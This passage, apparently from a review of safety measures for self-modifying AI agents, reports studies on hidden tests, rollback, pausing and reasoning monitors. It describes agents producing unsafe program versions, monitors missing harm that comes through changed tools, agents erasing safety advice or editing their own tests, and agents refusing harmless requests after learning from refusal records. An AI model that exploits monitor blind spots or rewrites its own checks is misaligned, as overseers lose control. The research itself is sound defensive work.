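| Monitoring the agent's reasoning | The monitor and its access to the reasoning |
| Safety advice in the prompt or memory | The advice itself |

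In Zhang and colleagues' 48 rescored archives, hidden tests exposed five faulty programs that had passed the expanded tests. One stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking one request updated the shared number, which made an outdated decision about another request look current. Hidden tests only detect such faults, so the system still needs a rule for what to run instead.

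A safety condition works best when it applies from the start. Starting from 24 correct programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an unsafe version at some point in 14 runs when the full tests were introduced late, and in none when they applied throughout. Only one of the 14 was still unsafe at the end, so inspecting only the final programs would have missed the other 13 failures.

Rollback can fail if the system relies on an old test result. Zhang and colleagues took the latest version from each run that had passed all the tests before the rules changed. Of these 72 versions, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and another 15 failed in other ways. Tallam's result suggests that a rollback has to restore the agent's memory as well as its instructions.

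Sometimes no earlier version is safe to restore. In 24 runs, Zhang and colleagues added a requirement that made every stored program incorrect, including the original. Pausing prevented unsafe actions until the language model produced a repair, which took one generation in 23 runs and two in the other.

Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools. If the fault is in a tool's code, the agent's reasoning before it uses the tool can look harmless.

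Advice in the prompt or memory takes little effort to add but is easier to lose. Zhao and colleagues found that records of past refusals made agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests. Self-improvement often rewrites the parts of an agent that hold such records and the added instructions that Shao and colleagues tried. A later edit could remove this advice unless designers lock it.

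The stronger remedies have the same weakness if the agent can edit the tests or the program that applies them. Zhang and colleagues assumed their test program was correct and never let the language model change it. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of such a system, but they haven't shown that this works.
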